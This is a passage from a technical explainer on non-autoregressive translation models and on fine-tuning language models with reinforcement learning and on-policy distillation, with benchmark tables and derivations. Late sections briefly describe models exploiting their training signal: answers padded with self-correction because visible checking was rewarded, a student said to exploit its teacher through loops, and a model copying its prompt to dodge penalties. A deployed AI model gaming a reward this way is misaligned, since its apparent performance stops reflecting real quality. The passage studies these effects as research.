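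The network still calculates all the vertices and links at the same time. Only following the path is sequential, and that takes very little computation. The probability of a translation Y is

P(Y | X) = sum over paths of (product of link probabilities) × (product of word probabilities)

There are too many paths to list, so training again uses dynamic programming. Let f(i, u) be the total probability of all partial paths that write the first i reference words and end at vertex u. With E(v, u) as the probability of the link from v to u,

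f(i, u) = pᵤ(yᵢ) × [sum over earlier vertices v of f(i − 1, v) × E(v, u)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the reference's total probability over all complete paths. One reference per sentence is enough because each training step mainly changes the paths that already fit that reference, so other paths can still store other translations.

Huang and colleagues compared the main methods on English-to-German translation:

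| Model | BLEU, human translations | BLEU, teacher's translations | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.79 | 19.99 | 15.3 |
| CTC | 18.42 | 25.52 | 14.6 |
| AXE | 20.40 | 23.53 | 14.2 |
| Order-agnostic cross-entropy | 22.4 | 26.1 | 14.2 |
| CTC with glancing training | 25.02 | 26.39 | 14.6 |
| Graph, fast decoding | 26.57 | 27.49 | 13.9 |
| Graph, beam search with a small language model | 27.25 | 27.91 | 7.0 |
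| Left-to-right | 28.07 | 28.54 | 1.0 |

Glancing training gives the model some of the reference words and trains it to predict the others. The graph model also uses it, so the fairest comparison is with the version of CTC that does. When both are trained on human translations, the graph model with fast decoding scores 1.55 points higher than that version. Training without a teacher lowers the graph model's score by less than a point, compared with eight points for the cross-entropy model. On Chinese-to-English translation, the graph model with beam search scored 24.49 after training on human translations, compared with 23.89 for the left-to-right model.

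### What BLEU misses

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?*, repeated the comparison with better measures. COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings, and here it gives scores out of 100. Three translators also marked errors, which Li and colleagues weighted by severity. BLEU and COMET are for German to English:

| Model | BLEU | COMET | Weighted errors |
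|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 32.04 | 84.72 | 177 |
| Graph | 32.26 | 83.32 | 229 |
| Training on whole-sentence scores | 30.32 | 81.15 | 301 |
| CTC | 30.52 | 80.06 | 361 |
| Filling masks in several passes | 30.25 | 77.14 | 376 |

The graph model had the highest BLEU score but made about 30% more errors than the left-to-right model. CTC and whole-sentence training, which still have the model choose each word independently, led to the most mistranslations and omissions.

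The graph model also repeated phrases. A single simple layer calculates each link from the current vertex, not from everything written so far. Li and colleagues found that a left-to-right model with only one decoder layer made similar repeats, and that adding a layer for the graph's links reduced them. A model can therefore repeat itself when it takes too little account of its earlier words, even if it does not ignore them completely. However, weak links between words also made parallel models less sensitive to damaged input.

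### Speed in a fair comparison

The 14- or 15-fold speedups come from translating one sentence at a time and comparing the speed with that of an ordinary left-to-right model. The advantage over the left-to-right model that Schmidt and colleagues redesigned for speed was only about half as large on a GPU and smaller still on a CPU.

Left-to-right models can drop many of the layers that write the output, which are their slow part, without losing quality. In *Deep Encoder, Shallow Decoder*, Kasai, Pappas and colleagues (2020) found that a left-to-right model with many layers for reading the source and a single layer for writing clearly outperformed strong parallel models of similar speed.

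Translating many sentences together narrows the speed gap further, because a left-to-right model can then work on all of them at once and keep the processor busy. Helcl, Haddow and Birch (2022) compared an efficient CTC model with left-to-right systems built for a speed competition in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, and found that the CTC model was faster only on a graphics processor with small batches. Shao and colleagues had found that their parallel model stayed more than five times as fast even in large batches, but they compared it with an ordinary left-to-right model.

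The best CTC model also had lower translation quality, although its BLEU score from English to German was almost the same as a left-to-right model's (47.8 against 47.9). On COMET, which used a different scale in this test, the CTC model scored 0.149 and the left-to-right model scored 0.388. Helcl and colleagues suspect that parallel models make unusual errors that BLEU hardly penalizes. In *CUNI Non-Autoregressive System for the WMT 22 Efficient Translation Shared Task*, Helcl (2022) reports that optimized left-to-right models were faster and better even when translating single sentences on a graphics processor, the setting that suits parallel models best.

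These fair comparisons used CTC models, so the speed advantage of the graph model over an optimized left-to-right system is less certain.

### One-pass models in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) describes writing a text in a single pass as still the fastest approach, and lists repetition, omissions and incoherence as its typical faults. *Transformer-Encoder Trees for Efficient Multilingual Machine Translation and Speech Translation* (2025) notes that the plain version of this approach always produces lower-quality output than left-to-right models.

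Researchers still develop these models for tasks where speed matters and the input leaves little choice of wording. *Towards Effective and Efficient Non-autoregressive decoders for Conformer and LLM-based ASR* (2025) applies parallel decoding to speech recognition, where the words follow the order of the recording. Parallel decoding is harder to apply to large language models. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) points out that developers would have to train them under the independence assumption, which is expensive at that size.

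Some recent translation work has moved to diffusion models. *Efficient One-to-Many Translation with Joint Multi-Stream Diffusion* (2026) describes a model that translates a sentence into several languages at once. *TRAC* (2026) concerns how much space a diffusion model should reserve for a translation, a problem that left-to-right models avoid by writing an end token. It also describes Diff-DAT, a 2025 system that adds diffusion to the graph model so that users can trade speed for quality.

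## Fine-tuning large language models on their own output

Developers of large language models use cross-entropy training first and whole-text training afterwards. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a vast collection of text word by word. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, again with cross-entropy. After these two stages, it writes its own answers and learns from their scores. By then, some of its answers are good enough to earn a useful score.

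Developers can also merge the last two stages. In *RASFT*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem several times and added its correct attempts to the expert's solution as training examples. They gave the expert's solution more weight when the model rarely succeeded. A small Qwen model trained this way averaged 27.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 13.5% after ordinary imitation. Without the model's own attempts, the average was still 25.1%, so most of the gain came from other changes to the loss.

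### Three kinds of feedback

The main methods differ in what the training program scores:

| Method | What it scores | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | The finished answer | One number, applied to every token |
| On-policy distillation | Each token the model wrote | A comparison with a teacher model's probability for that token |
| Feature matching | A short continuation | Its similarity to the reference and to the model's other continuations |

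Checkable rewards suit mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with the correct one or run tests. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, every token in a correct answer gets +1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

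Giving a whole answer a single score can reward wrong steps and penalize correct ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step in 1,000 solutions. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

On-policy distillation gives each token its own score. The model in training, the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher calculates how probable each token was in that context:

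score = log p(token), teacher − log p(token), student

Suppose the student gives "Dank" a probability of 0.5 after "Danke", and the teacher gives it 0.001. If the student generates "Danke Dank", the second word scores ln(0.001/0.5), or −6.2. This method avoids the mismatched targets of scheduled sampling because the teacher scores the words the student generated. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that recent open models, including Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, use it.

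### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi and colleagues developed a method that needs neither a checkable answer nor a teacher. In energy-based fine-tuning, the model's continuations of a text should have, on average, the same features as the reference continuations. For each context, the feature-matching loss is

Loss = ‖average φ of the model's continuations − average φ of the reference continuations‖²

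Here φ maps a continuation and its context to a vector, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between two such vectors. Training data usually contain only one reference continuation per context. Using its vector in place of the average adds a constant to the expected loss, which does not affect training.

If a continuation is a single token and φ records only which token it is, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, which equals the Brier score up to a constant. For longer continuations, the same idea applies to combinations of tokens. The loss is strictly proper if φ is detailed enough that only the true distribution matches every average. Real features can only approximate this condition.

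The model learns through REINFORCE, with this reward for a continuation ŷ when the reference is y:

r(ŷ) = 2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ)·(average φ of the model's other continuations)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The first term, for alignment, rewards similarity to the reference, and the second, for diversity, penalizes similarity to what the model already tends to write.

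The earlier example of words A and B, which human writers choose 60% and 40% of the time, shows why the second term matters. With single-token features, the average rewards are:

| Model's probability of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Training therefore settles at the true probability. With the alignment term alone, A would always score 1.2 and B 0.8, and the model would end up writing only A. Developers who want less variety can weaken the diversity term. Halving it in this example moves the balance to 0.7.

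The full procedure is:

1. Copy the starting model and freeze the copy, which becomes the feature network.
2. Choose many points in a reference text and have the model write several continuations of eight tokens from each.
3. Run these continuations and the reference's own next eight tokens through the frozen copy, and record its internal activity at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth.
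4. Calculate the rewards and update the model, usually with a small cross-entropy term added.

A further step, whitening, rescales the features so that a few strong or overlapping ones do not dominate the rest.

Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with imitation and reinforcement learning. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for coding and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion for translation. The reinforcement learning reward was passing all tests for code and BLEU for translation. Cross-entropy is for unseen reference texts:

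| Training | Coding: cross-entropy | Solved, greedy | Solved in 16 tries | Translation: cross-entropy | COMET, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 1.870 | 0.644 |
| Imitation | 0.289 | 48.3% | 72.8% | 1.782 | 0.717 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 53.5% | 75.2% | 2.454 | 0.697 |
| Energy-based | 0.207 | 54.8% | 77.1% | 1.670 | 0.725 |

Reinforcement learning did better in translation when it followed one round of imitation. It then got the highest BLEU score for greedy translations (19.5, compared with 18.5 for energy-based training from the same starting point), but it had also been trained with BLEU as its reward. Its typical errors were translations that began well and then drifted into lists of other languages, and programs that called functions they never defined.

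Energy-based training also works on raw code without tests, where this kind of reinforcement learning is impossible. Training on such code raised the success rate of single sampled attempts to 52.4%, compared with 46.7% after imitation learning.

### Why another loss lowered cross-entropy

Surprisingly, energy-based training reached a lower cross-entropy than training on cross-entropy itself. The coding loss fell to about 0.25 even without the added cross-entropy term, so that term does not explain the result. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the two losses have the same minimum if the features are detailed enough. They also show that feature matching with whitening approximates a cross-entropy loss for the whole continuation when the model is close to the true distribution.

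Imitation training stopped at a model with higher cross-entropy than another available model, so the result does not mean that cross-entropy has the wrong minimum. The imitation training settings may partly explain this. In translation, the single round of imitation used to prepare some models for further training raised the loss from 1.870 to 2.647, although the best imitation result was 1.782. All methods went through the data twice, but energy-based training takes longer per update, so a longer or better-tuned imitation run might narrow the gap.

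Reinforcement learning raised the loss because its reward doesn't depend on how people write. A model that always produces the same working program earns the full reward, but its cross-entropy is very high whenever the reference is a different program. A higher cross-entropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse code.

The feature network's knowledge of language made little difference. A network with random weights worked only slightly worse, and a larger network, with 7 billion parameters, worked no better.

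*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward for models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The reward measures how closely the network's internal activity during a short rollout resembles its activity on the reference. It has no diversity term, so by itself it favors the continuation most similar to the reference on average. The method adds ordinary cross-entropy to keep the model from forgetting what it has learned.

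### Why distillation favors one good answer

On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(student‖teacher), because the average score over the student's own tokens is the negative of this divergence. Cross-entropy training minimizes the forward divergence, D(teacher‖student).

Suppose the teacher writes "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" equally often, as in the earlier example, and the student has to choose its two words independently. The student can hedge, giving all four combinations a probability of 0.25, or it can commit to "Danke schön":

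| Student | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.69 | infinite |
| Commits | infinite | 0.69 |

The forward divergence penalizes the student for leaving out a good translation, and the reverse divergence penalizes it for writing a bad one. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that they also train the student in nearly the same way once it is close to the teacher, so the choice between them matters only when the gap is substantial.

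They also prove that forward training leaves the student more uncertain than its teacher. At the minimum, multiplying all the scores before softmax by a number slightly above or below 1 cannot lower the loss. This is possible only if the student's average entropy equals its average cross-entropy, which gives

entropy of student = entropy of teacher + forward divergence

The hedging student fits this exactly, with 1.39 = 0.69 + 0.69 nats. Because ordinary cross-entropy training is a special case, a fully trained language model's entropy should equal its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for the OLMo 2 models on the data each was last trained on. Such models therefore tend to assign too much probability to unlikely words, as GPT-2 does.

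One experiment tested what lowers entropy in on-policy distillation by training a small Qwen3 student with the forward and the reverse divergence, each on the student's own text and on the teacher's. The reverse divergence lowered entropy and the forward one raised it. The choice of text had an effect only a third to half as large, and training on the student's own text slightly raised entropy. Each combination was run once.

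### The cost in diversity

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares the divergences on reasoning tasks and reports that the reverse divergence gives better average accuracy but a lower chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The student also becomes a less reliable starting point for reinforcement learning.

A model's average accuracy can differ widely from the share of problems it solves at least once in 16 attempts. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem has a lower average accuracy, but it solves almost every problem at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can use those successes to improve the model.

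*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces part of the loss to places where the teacher is uncertain. A student trained with the reverse divergence does not converge to the teacher's range of options there, and its top choices keep changing.

Researchers disagree about whether the forward divergence is a safe alternative. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* found that the forward divergence kept entropy and answer length stable but gave the lowest accuracy, and so proposes a mixture weighted towards it. However, *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that when a 1.5-billion-parameter student was trained on its own text, training collapsed with the forward divergence but remained stable with the reverse divergence.

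### Where the teacher stops helping

A teacher model gives poor guidance when it has to continue a weak student model's text. *Less is More* (2026) describes a test in which the teacher finished mathematics solutions started by the student. After about 300 of the student's tokens, the teacher did no better than the student would have alone. Training on only the first 50 to 200 tokens of each answer worked better than training on the whole answer.

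*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern with other Qwen models. Scoring only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as scoring all of it, while scoring only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. On-policy distillation trains a model on contexts it generated itself, but the feedback is least useful late in a text, where exposure bias should matter most.

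In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), training on a fixed set of rollouts from the initial student often worked better than having the student generate new ones throughout training. The new rollouts grew longer and eventually contained more words such as "wait" and "hmm" than the teacher's answers.

### Distillation that increases repetition

On-policy distillation can make a model far more repetitive. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters could be compressed to less than a tenth of their size. In all three of their student–teacher pairs, the share of repetitive answers was close to zero early in training. Then, within about 30 training steps, it jumped to between 30% and 60%, nearly all answers ran to the length limit, and accuracy collapsed.

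Yu and colleagues found that the share of looping answers rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% afterward. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When they gave the teacher the beginning of such a loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence between student and teacher to about 1/63 of its original value, so the student's worst text appeared to match the teacher almost perfectly.

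The scores can strengthen a loop. Suppose the student gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.90, the teacher gives it 0.99, and only one other token is possible. The repeated token then scores ln(0.99/0.90), or +0.10, and the other token scores ln(0.01/0.10), or −2.3. Both scores push the student towards repetition. Luo and colleagues found that repeated tokens received higher scores than other tokens throughout training. Once loops became common, repeated tokens also made up more of the training data.

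This does not fully explain why the student enters more loops. Yu and colleagues describe the student as exploiting the teacher, but the usual update treats the text already written as fixed. It therefore does not directly reward a token for leading to a loop in which the two models' predictions will agree.

*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) offers another explanation for the growing length. If the student and teacher use different end tokens, the teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, so training can teach the student not to stop. A model that has finished its answer but cannot end the text has little left to write except repetitions. The 149 copies of a closing phrase would also fit this explanation.

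Better test scores do not rule out repetitive output. *SimpleOPD* (2026) describes a model whose scores rose modestly during distillation while repetition and cut-off answers increased substantially.

Cross-entropy training on good examples helps prevent the collapse. Luo and colleagues added complete reference solutions to each training step, along with a penalty for moving too far from the initial student. With OpenThinker3 as the teacher, repetition stayed near zero, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.1% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for plain distillation and 31.9% for imitation alone. With a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model as the teacher, repetition rose slightly near the end of training. That teacher loops more often than OpenThinker3, at least under greedy decoding.

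Yu and colleagues instead limited the size of the largest negative scores and directly raised the probability of tokens that the teacher favored but the student rarely wrote. These two changes increased accuracy from 6.9% to 20.2% and shortened the average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

### Loops under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can increase or reduce repetition, depending on what earns the reward. In one approach, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric rewards raised a Qwen3 model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while a method that compared answers in pairs and gradually introduced the criteria lowered it to 7.52.

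In mathematics, Xie and colleagues compared rubric rewards for the whole answer with separate rewards for each step:

| Training | Looping answers | Self-correction phrases per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 0.9 |
| Rubric reward for the whole answer | 48.1% | 25.4 |
| Rubric reward for each step | 26.5% | 14.8 |

An answer counted as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, repeated step headings or many duplicate paragraphs. This definition is broad, and some looping answers were still making progress. With step rewards, 42.5% of them were correct. The whole-answer reward slightly reduced the number of looping answers, but it also taught the model to keep correcting itself, because visible checking was rewarded.

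None of these comparisons shows what happens when the reward depends only on correct answers. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of two Phi-4 models, one trained with some reinforcement learning and one without, which looped at almost the same rate. Jelassi and colleagues' main results for energy-based fine-tuning include no repetition rate. The eight-token continuations that the model writes during this training start from reference text and are usually too short to repeat a sentence, so they provide little direct feedback about loops.

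### Putting loops into the reward

Developers can penalize loops directly. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) describes a penalty that is larger the earlier the repetition begins, which made training more stable. Liquid AI penalized repeated phrases only early in reinforcement learning. Loops almost disappeared during that stage, but the penalty was used alongside other rewards, so its separate effect is unclear.

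A penalty works better when it applies directly to the repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) concerns agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions and can get stuck repeating one. Penalizing each repeated action reduced the share of runs with loops to 15.0%, compared with 47.3% when the model received a single reward for the whole run. Rewarding only actions that exactly matched a reference left the rate at 52.7%, because the sampled actions nearly always earned the same reward and gave the model nothing to learn from.

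Penalties can also be too strong. In *RLNVR* (2025), the combined effect of several penalties, including one for repetition, outweighed the rewards for good text. The model learned to copy its prompt and other familiar text, which was safer than writing anything new. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance.

A measure of looping may not distinguish useful repetition from harmful repetition. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three such measures that mostly tracked the length of the text. By one of them, a fine-tuned model appeared to loop 29 times less than the original, but the difference came entirely from length. A repetition penalty then removed loops from both models. It hardly affected the original's accuracy but lowered the fine-tuned model's by 9.7 percentage points, apparently because the fine-tuned model's repeated passages were part of its reasoning.
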